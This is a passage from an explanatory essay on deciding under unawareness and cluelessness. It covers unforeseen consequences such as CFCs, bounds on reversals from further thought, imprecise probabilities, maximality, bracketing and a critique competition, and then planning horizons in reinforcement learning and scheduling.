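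Unlike a catch-all column, this number can reflect what people will do once they discover the unforeseen consequence. Suppose the manufacturer gives the new gas a 0.9 chance of a future she can describe, worth 10, and a 0.1 chance of one that isn't on her decision tree. If she expects that people could stop making the gas and undo any harm, she might value the second future at −40, and the gas is worth 9 − 4 = 5. If the harm would continue after production stopped, she might value it at −200, and the gas is worth 9 − 20 = −11. The second calculation is the right one for a gas that lasts for up to 150 years, but she would have needed to know that it lasts that long to choose it.

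Chess programs choose moves in much this way. They look some moves ahead, stop, and score the positions they have reached, because no computer can follow every game to its end. Their scores are good because programmers can test them on a huge number of finished games. A person about to release a new gas has no comparable set of past cases to test her number against, so it may be little better than the manufacturer's guess at *D*.

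### Learning where surprises are likely

Steele and Stefánsson see a puzzle behind all these attempts, which is that people seem to learn when to expect surprises even though nobody can foresee a particular one. Predicting the wheel in detail, for example, would have meant inventing it. Their solution is that a person can predict that she will become aware of something without predicting what it will be. People go to film festivals partly to discover kinds of film they have never heard of, and they can easily compare going with spending the evening at home.

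They suggest two warning signs. One is novelty, as when somebody uses a technology for the first time or on a much larger scale. The other is complexity, which people can judge by whether they have overlooked things before in similarly complicated situations.

In 1930, CFCs would have shown the first sign, because they were an almost untried family of chemicals that manufacturers were about to sell in large quantities. That might have justified looking for trouble. But many other new products would have shown it too, including ones that turned out to be harmless, and it gave no hint that anyone should look in the stratosphere. CFCs seemed safe because they were so unreactive, and the same property made them dangerous in the stratosphere.

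Expecting to learn of new possibilities may already constrain what a person should think. Steele and Stefánsson examine a principle they call *awareness reflection*, under which her current probabilities should match the average of those she expects to have later. Suppose she is deciding whether to go to the beach, has thought of sun and cloud, and suspects she has forgotten some other kind of weather. If she expects to give sun a probability of 0.4 once she remembers the other kind, then under this principle she should give sun 0.4 now.

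### Is unawareness just unfinished thinking?

Ben West (2026), in *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, applies a similar idea to a person's own reasoning. He argues that people often overlook a consequence because they have not finished thinking, even though they know all the relevant facts. Someone might know that people who give up beef partly replace it with meat from smaller animals, and that smaller animals spend more days in bad factory farms for each calorie they provide. She may still not have noticed that a campaign against beef could therefore increase the time animals spend in such farms. When a friend points this out, she learns what follows from facts she already knew.

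The researcher Anthony DiGiovanni thinks that unawareness can make expected values too imprecise to guide a choice. West replies by estimating how likely further thought is to reverse the verdict. Let *v* be a person's present estimate of how much better option A is than option B, and imagine the estimate she would reach if she could think forever. West assumes that she cannot predict whether more thought will raise or lower her estimate, because if she could, she should change it now. Mathematicians call a sequence of estimates with this property a *martingale*.

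Let *R* be the expected total of the squares of all her future revisions. For a martingale, this equals the variance of the final estimate around *v*. A standard result called Cantelli's inequality then gives

probability of a reversal ≤ 1/(1 + *v*²/*R*).

If *v* = 2 and *R* = 1, the bound is 1/(1 + 4) = 20%. The chance of a reversal comes close to this worst case only if the final estimate has about a 20% chance of being just below 0 and an 80% chance of being about 2.5, which gives the required average of 2 and variance of 1. If the final estimate followed a bell curve with the same average and variance, the chance of a reversal would be only about 2%.

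The bound is more useful for deciding when she can stop thinking than for deciding what to choose. If *v* really is the average of where her thinking might end up, A is the better bet even when a reversal is quite likely. A high bound suggests that more thought could be worth the time.

To use it, she has to estimate *R* from the revisions she has already made. West suggests a "stick-breaking" model, in which each new consideration uses up part of the movement that remains. In a simple version, suppose the squares of her first three revisions were 4, 2 and 1. If they keep halving, the rest will be 0.5, 0.25 and so on, which add up to 1, so *R* = 1. But suppose her next revision takes *v* from 2 to −1, so its square is 9. If she expects the halving to start again from there, *R* is now 9 and the bound on another reversal is 90%, so the surprise makes her less sure that she has finished.

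### Do the largest considerations come first?

The estimate of *R* depends on people tending to think of the larger considerations first. West thinks they usually do, at least by their own standards. Someone choosing between two research projects will ask how useful the results would be long before she asks which one her friend Bob thinks is cooler. Bob's opinion might turn out to matter most, perhaps because he becomes a powerful politician, but given what she knew, she was right to consider it last.

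If West is right, people who have thought hard about a question should seldom discover later that facts they already had support the opposite conclusion. He believes such cases are rare and that the most convincing reversals came from facts nobody knew at the time, though he admits his evidence is partly anecdotal.

The history of CFCs after 1970 is awkward for West. In 1971 Lovelock sailed towards Antarctica and found the gases in the air all the way there. According to Lawrence Hall of Science's *OZ5. A Mystery Solved*, he wrote in his 1973 paper that they posed "no conceivable hazard". Molina and Rowland began work that autumn and needed only four months to identify one. Schummer reports that they did no new experiments, because other scientists had already published all the data they used. So the most important consideration came late, and it came from combining known facts. West could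 answer that the facts were spread among specialists until Rowland read Lovelock's paper and had them all. But most large decisions depend on knowledge that is spread among specialists.

Readers of West's essay questioned whether anyone can estimate *R* outside a game. He had used the chess program Stockfish as his model because it searches for longer when its preferred move keeps changing. In one of his examples, it switches moves on its 16th round of analysis, switches back on the 18th, and stops on the 20th after choosing the same move three rounds in a row. Jim Buhler asked whether the argument would still hold if the player could not see where the opponent's pieces were. Pedro Afonso objected that chess programs judge positions well because they have learned from many similar ones, and can fail badly on unfamiliar ones. Nobody can assume that the future will resemble the past so closely.

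West replied that Cantelli's inequality holds for any distribution, but conceded that the estimate of *R* does not, and that some scepticism about the estimate is reasonable. He also said that the comparison with chess would be weaker if Stockfish's rule works only because programmers have finely tuned it. He still thinks that asking how large *R* is counts as progress, because whether acting is justified depends on the answer.

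The concession matters because rare, large revisions can make up most of *R* even when a person's record contains none of them. Suppose *v* = 2 and her past revisions suggest that *R* = 1, but there is also a one-in-a-thousand chance that she has missed a consideration that would move her estimate by 100 in either direction. This adds 0.001 × 100² = 10 to *R*, and the bound rises from 20% to 73%. The real chance of a reversal has hardly changed, but the bound is now too high to show that it is low.

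West says his argument is about making the best use of the information a person has, which may be bad. He treats whatever is left over as ordinary uncertainty, which standard probability can handle. The manufacturer in 1930 could not have handled ozone loss this way, because she had no description of it to assign a probability to. Even if she had thought about refrigerants until *R* was close to zero, her table would have had no column for the ozone layer.

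## Do unforeseen consequences cancel out, and can we choose if they do not?

The refrigerator manufacturer of 1930 could have ignored the consequences she hadn't thought of if they were equally likely and equally bad with either gas. People make a similar assumption all the time. A doctor who saves a patient doesn't ask what the patient's remote descendants will do. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), the philosopher James Lenman argued that our ignorance of such remote consequences is a serious problem for *consequentialists*, who think that only the consequences of an act make it right or wrong.

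Lenman imagined a bandit in southern Germany around 100 BC who kills everyone in a village except a pregnant woman, whom he spares on a whim. She is a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. If only consequences count, the bandit may have done wrong by sparing her, though nobody alive at the time could have known it. Lenman thought that the consequences we can foresee are a tiny fraction of the total, so consequentialists have almost no idea which acts are right.

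Trivial acts can have large consequences. Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), considers someone who stops to help an old lady across the road. Both of them reach every later point on their journeys at a different time, and they delay other people by a few seconds, and those people delay others. Some of these people will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds are enough for a different sperm to fertilise the egg. A different child is born, lives a different life and has different descendants. Greaves adds that this should also trouble people who aren't consequentialists, because any plausible moral theory gives consequences some weight.

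### Why remote effects don't fade away

An act's remote effects can be large enough to matter. A child who owes her existence to a traffic delay affects the world as much as any other child, and the number of people who owe their existence to the delay tends to grow with each generation. This counts against G. E. Moore's suggestion in 1903 that the effects of an act become trifling with time, and against J. J. C. Smart's later comparison of them to the furthest ripples on a pond.

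Greaves uses the mathematics of random walks to answer the other reason, that good and bad effects cancel out. Suppose an act has *n* remote effects, each independently worth +1 or −1 with equal probability. The average total is zero, but the typical size of the total is about √*n*, which is 10 for a hundred effects and 1,000 for a million. As *n* increases, this typical size shrinks relative to the number of effects but grows in absolute terms, and we have to compare that absolute size with the benefit of helping an old lady across a road.

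Suppose act A has a foreseeable advantage of 10 over act B, and the difference between their unforeseen effects (A's minus B's) follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 100. A turns out worse whenever the unforeseen difference is below −10, a tenth of a standard deviation below the average. This happens about 46% of the time.

Samuel Elgin made a similar calculation in *The Unreliability of Foreseeable Consequences* (2015). He gave each of two acts 1,000 unforeseen effects, each as likely to be good as bad, and gave act A a foreseeable advantage of 10. Act B still had a more than 40% chance of turning out better. If each effect is worth one unit, a million effects per act would raise that chance to 49.7%. Elgin concluded that choosing by foreseeable consequences is barely more reliable than choosing at random.

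Yet A's expected advantage is still 10, the same as it would be without unforeseen effects. Elgin's percentages measure how often A does better, but not by how much. Suppose two people each face 400 choices like this one, with unforeseen effects that are independent from one choice to the next. One always picks the favoured act and the other always picks its rival. The first can expect to do better by 4,000 in total, with a standard deviation of 100 × √400 = 2,000, so she does better about 98% of the time.

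Greaves therefore separates two meanings of "better". An act is *objectively* better if its consequences will in fact be better, and she agrees that we can almost never know this. It is *subjectively* better if it has the higher expected value given what the chooser believes, which we can know provided the unforeseen effects average out to zero.

### When the unknown effects drop out

Greaves thinks unforeseen consequences do average out to zero in cases like the old lady's. For every story in which helping her leads to an extra murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which *not* helping her does. If we give the two stories equal probability, they contribute nothing to the difference in expected value, even though only one of the acts may in fact produce a dictator. Greaves calls this *simple cluelessness* and thinks it gives us no trouble in choosing.

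Lenman had already objected to this kind of reasoning because it depends on the *principle of indifference*, which requires us to give equal probabilities to possibilities when we have no more reason to believe one than another. The principle can produce contradictory probabilities. Suppose somebody is about to take a book from a shelf, and we know only that each book has a cover of one colour. The principle gives red a probability of one half if we divide the possibilities into "red" and "not red", but one tenth if we divide them into ten colours.

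Greaves concedes that the unrestricted principle is false and that nobody knows how to state the right restricted version. But she thinks that if we rejected every version, we couldn't interpret medical trials, because the usual analysis starts from probabilities that favour no particular answer. Someone would also clearly be making a mistake if they gave a probability of 0.9 to the story where helping leads to the dictator, while admitting they had no reason to favour it over its counterpart.

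Simon Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, accepts that the old lady's case is harmless but objects that Greaves's test for it is too strict. Helping the lady makes it more likely that in five years we will have become her friend or fallen in love with her son, and these outcomes have no equally probable counterparts in which we walked past her. Friederich suggests requiring only that we have no reason to think the unforeseeable consequences of either act would tend to be substantially better than those of the other.

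Friederich also offers an explanation of why such cases are harmless. Helping the lady leads to the birth of a particular child only because very many other details of that day's traffic fell into place. Following the philosopher James Woodward, he calls a causal link *sensitive* if small changes in circumstances would break it. The link between smoking and lung cancer is fairly *insensitive*, because it holds for people with very different genes and histories. Friederich thinks that unforeseeable effects are usually harmless when the links are sensitive and troublesome when they are not. He allows for exceptions, such as a traveller at an unmarked fork who knows that her choice of road will decide whether she catches her boat, but has no reason to prefer either road.

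### When there are reasons on both sides

Greaves thinks there is a real problem when the reasons about unforeseeable effects are specific and point in different directions. She calls this *complex cluelessness*, and says it arises between acts A and B under three conditions:

1. We have some reasons to think that A's unforeseeable consequences would systematically tend to be substantially better than B's.
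2. We have some reasons to think that B's would systematically tend to be substantially better than A's.
3. It is unclear how to weigh these reasons against one another.

Her main example is the Against Malaria Foundation, which hands out bednets treated with insecticide. Charity evaluators rank it highly because it prevents deaths among children under five. But each survivor adds one person to the population for perhaps sixty years and may have children. Lower child mortality also changes how many children other parents choose to have. Some people argue that the world already has too many people, and others that it has too few. The political scientist Emily Clough has also warned that when outsiders pay for health services, governments may do less to provide them and citizens may stop demanding them.

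Suppose handing out the nets is directly worth 10, and its effect through population is worth either +500 or −500. If the two are equally probable, the nets are worth 10 overall. But if the probability of the bad effect is 0.52, they are worth 10 + 0.48 × 500 − 0.52 × 500 = −10. To recommend the nets, we need to know that this probability is below 0.51. We could appeal to symmetry in the case of the old lady, but the arguments for and against overpopulation are not symmetrical. Greaves points out that no sensible principle requires us to give a claim a probability of exactly one half whenever the arguments about it are inconclusive.

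One response, which Greaves herself has favoured, is to choose projects mainly for their expected long-term effects, instead of hoping that the long-term effects of bednets are good. Friederich doubts that this helps. He argues that serious attempts to shape the distant future are prone to backfire because their effects are inherently hard to predict. He is more hopeful about attempts to do good in the near term.

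### Choosing with a set of probabilities

If a person's evidence does not single out one probability distribution, she might instead use the set of all distributions that it allows. Such a set is called *imprecise probabilities*.

The conservationist now knows that the moth may move to native plants. Suppose release is worth 100 if the moth sticks to prickly pear and −150 if it spreads to native plants, while carrying on by hand is worth 0. If the probability of spreading is *p*, release has an expected value of 100(1 − *p*) − 150*p* = 100 − 250*p*. Her evidence allows any value of *p* from 0.2 to 0.6.

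| Probability that the moth spreads | Release | Carry on by hand | Release with a grant worth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50 | 0 | 55 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.6 | −50 | 0 | −45 |

The conservationist needs a rule for choosing when different rows favour different options. Under *maximality*, an option is permissible unless some other option has a higher expected value on every distribution in the set. Release is better than carrying on in the first row but worse in the last, so she may do either.

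The last column shows how this differs from a tie. Buridan's ass stands between two equally good piles of hay, and if someone adds a handful to one pile, the donkey should choose that one. But if someone offers the conservationist a grant worth 5 for releasing the moth, release is still worse than carrying on if *p* is 0.6, and both options remain permissible. The grant would have to be worth more than 50 to make release the only permissible choice. Philosophers call such options *incomparable* and say they are insensitive to mild sweetening.

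Options can sometimes be compared even when probabilities are imprecise. If cage tests of the moth's diet narrowed *p* to between 0.1 and 0.3, release would be worth between 25 and 75, and the conservationist should release the moth. Two options can also be comparable when their ranges of value overlap. The risk of a flood, for example, can make the value of both options very imprecise without changing the difference between them.

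Greaves is not convinced that maximality describes cluelessness well. It treats both options as permissible, as it would for the donkey choosing between two equal piles of hay, and few people would agonise over that choice. She considers a stricter rule, which permits an option only if no rival does better on *any* distribution. This forbids both options in the moth example, which seems no more helpful. The account she finds most promising holds that it is indeterminate whether each option is permissible, so the chooser wants to follow the rule but cannot find out what it requires. She also leaves open the possibility that the whole approach is a mistake, and that a rational person settles on precise probabilities and maximises expected value.

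### Charity and the distant future

The philosopher Andreas Mogensen applied maximality to charity in *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021). *Effective altruists*, who try to do as much good as they can with their resources, generally think it is much better to give to the Against Malaria Foundation than to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to seriously ill children. Mogensen argued that if indirect effects are as important and as hard to assess as they seem, some reasonable distributions will favour Make-A-Wish. Under maximality, a donor who cares only about total consequences may then give to either.

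This does not mean the two gifts are equally good. Mogensen concluded that we lack a convincing decision theory that gives weight to the distant future, accounts for how little we know about it, and still supports the usual priorities of effective altruists.

In 2025 Anthony DiGiovanni, the researcher whom Ben West was answering, extended the problem to nearly everything an impartial altruist might do. PhilEvents' *CFP*, a call for critiques of his work, summarises his claim as being that our evidence about long-run consequences is too coarse to tell us which of two acts does more good. His argument has three premises:

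1. To prefer one act to another on impartial grounds, we need reason to expect that an idealised version of ourselves, who could work out all the possible consequences, would give it the higher expected value.
2. If our understanding of the possible consequences is coarse enough, we have no such reason.
3. Our understanding of the consequences of any act, across all of space and time, is that coarse.

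It follows that nobody has an impartial justification for preferring any act to any other. Unawareness makes the third premise more plausible. A donor who doubts her figures can at least list the effects of population growth, but she must also allow for effects she has not thought of or can describe only vaguely. DiGiovanni thinks any single number for these would be arbitrary, so he represents an act's value by a range. He stresses that the range does not contain a true figure that a little more thought would reveal.

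### Why lunch is still safe

DiGiovanni gives two reasons why this argument does not leave us clueless about whether to eat a sandwich, as long as the purpose is only to have lunch. First, we understand how sandwiches and stomachs work well enough to be confident that a sandwich will not kill us. Second, people have a long record of solving problems of this size, and the surprises they meet are usually small variations on what they expected. The value of lunch is still a range, but the whole range is above zero.

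DiGiovanni thinks neither reason applies to the good of the whole world over all time. We understand little about how advanced technology or future civilisations will develop, and nobody can check a guess about them against results. History is discouraging too. He cites Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill, who suggest that someone in the Middle Ages who wanted to benefit the distant future would probably have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by force, and would not have thought of speeding up science. More recently, people who warned about the dangers of advanced AI may have encouraged others to found the companies that are building it.

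DiGiovanni accepts that superforecasters can give useful probabilities for events such as the end of a war. He doubts that this skill carries over to comparing the value of consequences centuries away, where the important causes may be unlike any we know.

Greaves notes that choosing a career, having a child and going to war all satisfy her three conditions for complex cluelessness, yet most people make such choices using judgment, without being paralysed. She suggests that effective altruists may be too troubled by the same arbitrariness, or that her conditions may leave out whatever makes their case feel so much worse. DiGiovanni would answer that these choices differ in how imprecise the values are, and that a person deciding about her own career usually cares about a much smaller part of the world.

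### Acting on a best guess

In August 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion website, published selected critiques of DiGiovanni's argument that had been entered in an essay competition. Tremlett and Aldred (2026), in *Announcing*, offered about $7,000 in prizes, plus up to $50,000 for an original solution or a critique decisive enough to move the debate. The judges were DiGiovanni, Mogensen and the researcher Jesse Clifton. Their shortlist of runners-up included Ben West's essay, which bounds the chance that further thought will reverse a verdict, and one by Michael Dickens, which defends the most familiar reply, acting on a best guess.

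If pressed for a single probability that the moth will spread, the conservationist might say 0.38. Releasing it would then have an expected value of 100 − 250 × 0.38 = 5, so she should release it. Defenders of best guesses point out that she has to do something, and that even a poor estimate may contain some information.

DiGiovanni objects that she has no more reason to say 0.38 than 0.42, which would make release worth −5. If she had a reason to prefer one figure, she should already have removed the other from her set. He grants that her hunch is evidence, but thinks it should be weighed with the rest and may not be strong enough to settle the choice. He also does not think she can assume that her hunches about remote consequences are at least slightly better than chance, since she has reasons both to trust and to distrust them, and would have to weigh those reasons too.

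But the limits of her range, 0.2 and 0.6, are also somewhat arbitrary, as DiGiovanni admits. He thinks vague limits are a lesser fault than a precise number, because she claims less by giving them. Someone who prefers best guesses can reply that maximality only moves the arbitrariness, because the conservationist avoids making up a probability but then has to pick an option without a reason.

Critics have also argued that people with incomparable options can be led into losing for certain. Suppose the conservationist has the right to release the moth with the grant. She may swap this for carrying on by hand, since the two are incomparable. She may then swap carrying on for release *without* the grant, since those are incomparable too. She is now certainly worse off than at the start, by the value of the grant. DiGiovanni replies that maximality permits these swaps but never requires them,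 so the conservationist can remember that she gave up the grant and refuse the second swap. In *The Learning Trap*, dan.pandori (2026) tried to get past this exchange of intuitions by building simulated agents and comparing their results.

### Bracketing

Many people feel that a donor should set aside the consequences she is clueless about and decide based on the rest. Kollin, Clifton, DiGiovanni and Macé turned this idea into a theory in 2025 and called it *bracketing*. *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026), a pseudonymous essay that shared second prize, describes two versions. In *bottom-up* bracketing, we leave out each person for whom it is indeterminate which option is better, then add up the effects on everyone else. In *top-down* bracketing, we look for the largest groups of people for which the comparison is determinate when we add up the effects on everyone in the group.

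The two versions can give different answers. Suppose that if we choose A over B, Ann loses 1, and one of Ben and Cal gains 10 while the other loses 5. The probability that Ben is the one who gains may be anything from 0.1 to 0.9.

| | Expected gain from choosing A over B |
|---|---|
| Ann | −1 |
| Ben | between −3.5 and 8.5 |
| Cal | between −3.5 and 8.5 |
| Ben and Cal together | 5 |
| All three | 4 |

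In bottom-up bracketing, we leave out Ben and Cal and consider only Ann, so we should choose B. In top-down bracketing, we can compare the options for all three together, so we should choose A.

Kollin and his colleagues rejected the bottom-up version. *Impartial Partially* defends it by arguing that altruistic reasons come from individual people. Ann has a complaint against A, and neither Ben nor Cal has a determinate complaint against B. On this view, A's higher total does not entitle anyone to override Ann. This argument moved DiGiovanni somewhat towards the bottom-up version.

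Mogensen pointed out that the verdict may depend on how we identify people. In the example above, if we speak of "the lucky one" and "the unlucky one" instead of Ben and Cal, A is certainly worth 10 to the first and −5 to the second. Nobody is left out any more, the total is 10 − 5 − 1 = 4, and bottom-up bracketing recommends A. A defender needs a reason to prefer one way of naming the same people.

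Bracketing may also fail in the cases it was meant to settle. DiGiovanni thinks that a gift to the Against Malaria Foundation is good for some people in the far future and bad for others, and that we are clueless about the balance. If so, leaving out the people whose own outcomes are unclear still leaves far-future effects to weigh, and the donor can't compare her options.

### Degrees of better

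Other critics blame maximality itself. EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026) lists several essays against it, including the other joint second-prize winner, Magnus Vinding's *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*. Suppose an act is worth between 0.1 and 100 more than doing nothing. Under maximality, we should do it. If we look slightly further ahead and the range widens to between −0.1 and 100, doing nothing becomes equally permissible. Vinding finds it implausible that such a small change in the evidence should matter so much, especially as the ends of the range are vague.

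He proposes that one option can be better than another *to a degree*. For a range that extends from a low value *L* below zero to a high value *H* above it, his simplest measure is

degree = (*H* + *L*) / (*H* − *L*).

This is the share of the range above zero minus the share below it. A range from −0.1 to 100 scores about 0.998, so the small change hardly affects the score. The conservationist's range for release, from −50 to 50, scores 0. The grant shifts it to between −45 and 55, which scores 10/100 = 0.1, so a small improvement now raises the score.

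To compare two uncertain acts, Vinding subtracts the midpoint of one act's range from the midpoint of the other's and divides the difference by half their combined width. Clifton objected that adding the same background consequences to both acts can then reverse the result. Vinding replied with an example showing how this can happen, in which *Z* is something that will occur whichever act we choose and its expected value varies across four distributions.

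| Distribution | A | B | *Z* | A with *Z* | B with *Z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| 3 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | −1 | −2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Midpoint of range | 0 | −1 | | −1 | 0 |

Adding *Z* switches the rule's preference from A to B, although the difference between A and B on each distribution is the same as before. Vinding is prepared to accept this, since the reversal can happen only where maximality gives no ranking, and he offers the midpoint rule only as an illustration. But the rule has a serious drawback, because under it the conservationist could no longer ignore floods. Clifton suggested using the midpoint of the *differences* instead, which avoids the reversal but can produce cyclic preferences, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A.

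DiGiovanni doubts graded comparison more generally. When he considers the total consequences of two acts, he sees no reason to think the upper end of the range is further from zero than the lower end. If the ends are that vague, we can't use a graded measure to judge either act better to any degree. Vinding replies that the evidence for some strategies, such as doing research to improve our estimates, is stronger than the evidence against them.

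### Options that are never the best

The winning essay, by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, accepts imprecise probabilities and tries to show that they rule out more than DiGiovanni thinks. His argument requires more than two options.

Suppose an aid worker must send a parcel to a village that has one of two diseases. The probability that it is the first could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9. She can send a medicine that cures 100 people of the first disease, a medicine that cures 100 people of the second, or vitamins that are certain to help 20 people. The table shows the expected number of people she helps.

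| Probability of the first disease | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine for the first disease | 10 | 50 | 90 |
| Medicine for the second disease | 90 | 50 | 10 |
| Vitamins | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Toss a coin to choose the medicine | 50 | 50 | 50 |

With only the first three options, maximality permits her to send vitamins, because neither medicine beats them in every column. Yet the vitamins are not the best option on any distribution. If she adds the coin toss to her list, maximality forbids her to send vitamins, because the coin toss beats them on every distribution. Under standard assumptions, whenever an option is best on no distribution, some way of randomising among the others beats it on all of them.

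Thornley concludes that it is wrong to choose an option that is best on no distribution, and permissible to choose one that is the single best on at least one. The aid worker can find a permissible option by taking the probability she would give if pressed for a number, and using it to choose the option with the highest expected value. This is close to acting on a best guess, though she need not claim that her number is better than the others in the set.

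Clifton praised the argument but had several doubts. One is that the aid worker's reason for preferring the coin toss to sending vitamins disappears once the coin lands, because the medicine it picks is again incomparable with the vitamins. Another is that we may not be able to tell which real options are best on some distribution. Thornley argues that giving exactly $5 to a charity is not best on any distribution, because no amount of reflection would show that it does more good than both $4.99 and $5.01. But the same test could rule out almost any option if we describe it precisely enough.

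Clifton's main reservation is that being best on one probability distribution is very weak support for an option. Staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be the best choice for a researcher on one distribution but a terrible choice on another, under which the researcher should leave to campaign for a pause. He would not let such weak support override other plausible moral views.

Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that the competition drew 76 essays and that the judges did not award the large prize because their minds had "not been significantly changed". This is only weak evidence that DiGiovanni is right, since he was judging critiques of his own argument alongside two people who had published related work. But each winning proposal faces substantial objections, regardless of who makes them, and no proposal yet ranks all options without some arbitrary step.

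Someone who accepts DiGiovanni's argument can still have reasons to choose, because the argument concerns only the impartial total of all consequences. He suggests that other considerations, such as honesty and compassion, may decide between options whose totals can't be compared. A donor may prefer bednets because she cares about the children who will sleep under them. The conservationist may likewise have taken the job to protect one stretch of country for the next few decades, and she can learn a good deal about that from cage tests and field surveys.

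## How far ahead should a plan reach?

A conservationist who cares about a valley over the next thirty years has to choose a planning horizon, the number of those years she considers when deciding what to do this season. If her model of the valley were exact and she could do unlimited calculation, planning for all thirty would be at least as good as planning for fewer. But people learn their models from limited experience, so a shorter horizon can lead to a better choice.

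### Two ways to lose

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues explained why in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (2015). They studied a planner who is in one of several states at each step, chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to another state with some probability. She doesn't know these probabilities, so she estimates them from experience. She then works out which *policy* (a rule that gives an action for every state) would be best if her estimates were correct, and follows it in the real world.

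The task fixes how many steps count towards her final score, and she chooses how many to count when planning. Jiang and colleagues set both numbers with a discount factor γ, so that a reward *t* steps away counts for γ^*t* of its size. The horizon is then 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 steps if γ is 0.9 and 100 steps if it is 0.99. If *L* is the true horizon, *H* the planning horizon and *R* the largest reward available in one step, their main result says that, with high probability,

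loss ≤ *R* × (*L* − *H*) + *R* × 2*cH*².

The loss is how far her policy falls short of the best possible one. The first term is the loss from ignoring later rewards, which disappears when *H* reaches *L*. The second is the loss from trusting an inaccurate model. It contains *H* squared because the planner can make an error at each of *H* steps, and each error can misjudge up to *H* steps' worth of later reward. The number *c* measures how wrong the model may be:

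*c* = √( ln(2*SA*Π/δ) / 2*n* ).

Here *S* and *A* are the numbers of states and actions, *n* is how often she has tried each action in each state, δ is the small probability that the bound fails, and Π is the number of policies that could be best at her planning horizon. As *n* grows, *c* shrinks.

The table gives the bound for a task with a true horizon of 10 steps and a largest reward of 1. It does not account for Π, and so *c*, growing somewhat with the horizon.

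| Planning horizon | Loss from ignoring later rewards | Total if *c* = 0.1 | Total if *c* = 0.04 | Total if *c* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 9 | 9.2 | 9.1 | 9.0 |
| 2 steps | 8 | 8.8 | 8.3 | 8.1 |
| 5 steps | 5 | 10.0 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| 10 steps | 0 | 20.0 | 8.0 | 2.0 |

With the least data, a two-step plan has the lowest total. The planner should look five steps ahead with about six times as much data, and all ten steps ahead with a hundred times as much. Between these points, quadrupling the data roughly doubles the best horizon.

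Planning further ahead makes a planner more vulnerable to errors in her estimated probabilities. If she looks only one step ahead, she chooses the action with the largest immediate reward, so these errors can't affect her choice. As she looks further, there are more policies that could come out best under some set of estimates. Π is the number of these policies. In a problem with ten states and two actions, Π is at least 256 out of 1,024 possible policies if the horizon is long enough. The larger Π is, the more easily a chance pattern in the data can lead her to a bad policy, which statisticians call *overfitting*.

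Jiang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 randomly generated problems of that size, with a true horizon of 100 steps. They gave the planner between 5 and 50 short runs of experience. As it planned further ahead, its loss first fell and then rose. The best discount factor increased with the amount of data but on average stayed below 0.65, which corresponds to looking about three steps ahead. However, random problems favour short plans because each action can lead to any of five of the ten states, so its influence soon fades.

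The bound is too pessimistic to use for choosing a horizon. To bring *c* down to 0.1 in one of these small problems, the planner would have to try each action about 680 times in each state. Jiang and colleagues suggest a more practical method called *cross-validation*, in which the planner uses part of her data to make plans at several horizons and checks each plan against the rest. No fixed horizon did well for every amount of data, but this method came close to the best horizon for each amount.

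Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, call the original bound loose because it ignores the structure of the problem. Their own bound depends on how much an action can change what happens next and how much better some states are than others. If actions have no influence on the next state, a planner loses nothing by looking only one step ahead. They also consider planners who can't tell some states apart. These planners have to average the prospects of those states, so their situations differ less from one another and they gain less from a long plan. Lefebvre and Durand conclude that a shorter horizon "might be beneficial", especially in such cases.

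### Plan several steps, take one

A short horizon doesn't commit anyone to a short project. In *receding-horizon control*, a planner repeats four steps:

1. Observe the current situation.
2. Work out the best sequence of actions for the next *H* steps.
3. Take only the first of them.
4. Observe the result and plan again, with the horizon now one step further on.

Take the owner of a battery that holds one unit of electricity. In any hour she can buy a unit, sell the one she has or wait, and she pays a fee of 10 for each purchase. The price will be 20, 26, 32 and 50 over the next four hours and will then fall. With a three-hour horizon, she acts as follows:

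- In hour 1 she can foresee prices of 20, 26 and 32. Buying now and selling in hour 3 would earn 32 − 20 − 10 = 2, so she buys.
- In hour 2 she can also foresee the price of 50. She drops her plan to sell in hour 3.
- In hour 3 she waits.
- In hour 4 she sells for 50 and has made 50 − 20 − 10 = 20.

No plan for all four hours could have earned more. With a two-hour horizon, she would not buy in hour 1 or hour 2, because a rise of 6 in the next hour doesn't cover the fee. She would buy at 32 in hour 3, sell at 50 and make only 8. With a one-hour horizon, she would never buy.

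Three hours was enough because nothing later could have made the first decision wrong. Even if the price had collapsed after hour 3, the owner could have sold at 32 and come out ahead. *How long is long enough?* (2024) calls a planning horizon with this property a *forecast horizon*. *Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling* (2026) uses a related idea, the *effective planning horizon*, which is the length beyond which more information about the future does not increase profit.

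When the model is exact and later rewards count for less, the horizon needed for a near-perfect plan grows slowly, with the logarithm of the precision required, according to a formula in *Dual dynamic programming for stochastic programs over an infinite horizon* (2023). If each step counts for a tenth less than the one before, making the plan ten times more precise takes about 23 more steps.

### Delayed rewards and distant cliffs

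The battery owner who planned two hours ahead did badly because her reward came too late for her to count it. Short plans can do much more damage when a loss comes late and the planner can't undo the act that causes it.

Suppose a fishery manager must decide whether to license a large fleet or a small one, and can't withdraw the licences afterwards. The large fleet will catch 10 a year for three years, after which the stock will collapse, leaving nothing to catch. The small fleet will catch 6 a year indefinitely. Over three years, the large fleet catches more, by 30 to 18. A four-year plan includes the collapse but still favours the large fleet, by 30 to 24. Only a plan of six years or more favours the small fleet. Planning again each year won't prevent the collapse, because the large fleet will already have its licences.

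A planner can compensate by putting a value on the situation at the end of the plan, as chess programs do. If the manager counts a living stock of fish as worth 20 after three years, the small fleet comes out ahead, 38 to 30. But choosing that number takes some knowledge of the longer future, so this only helps if he can judge the value of a healthy stock better than he can forecast each year's catch.

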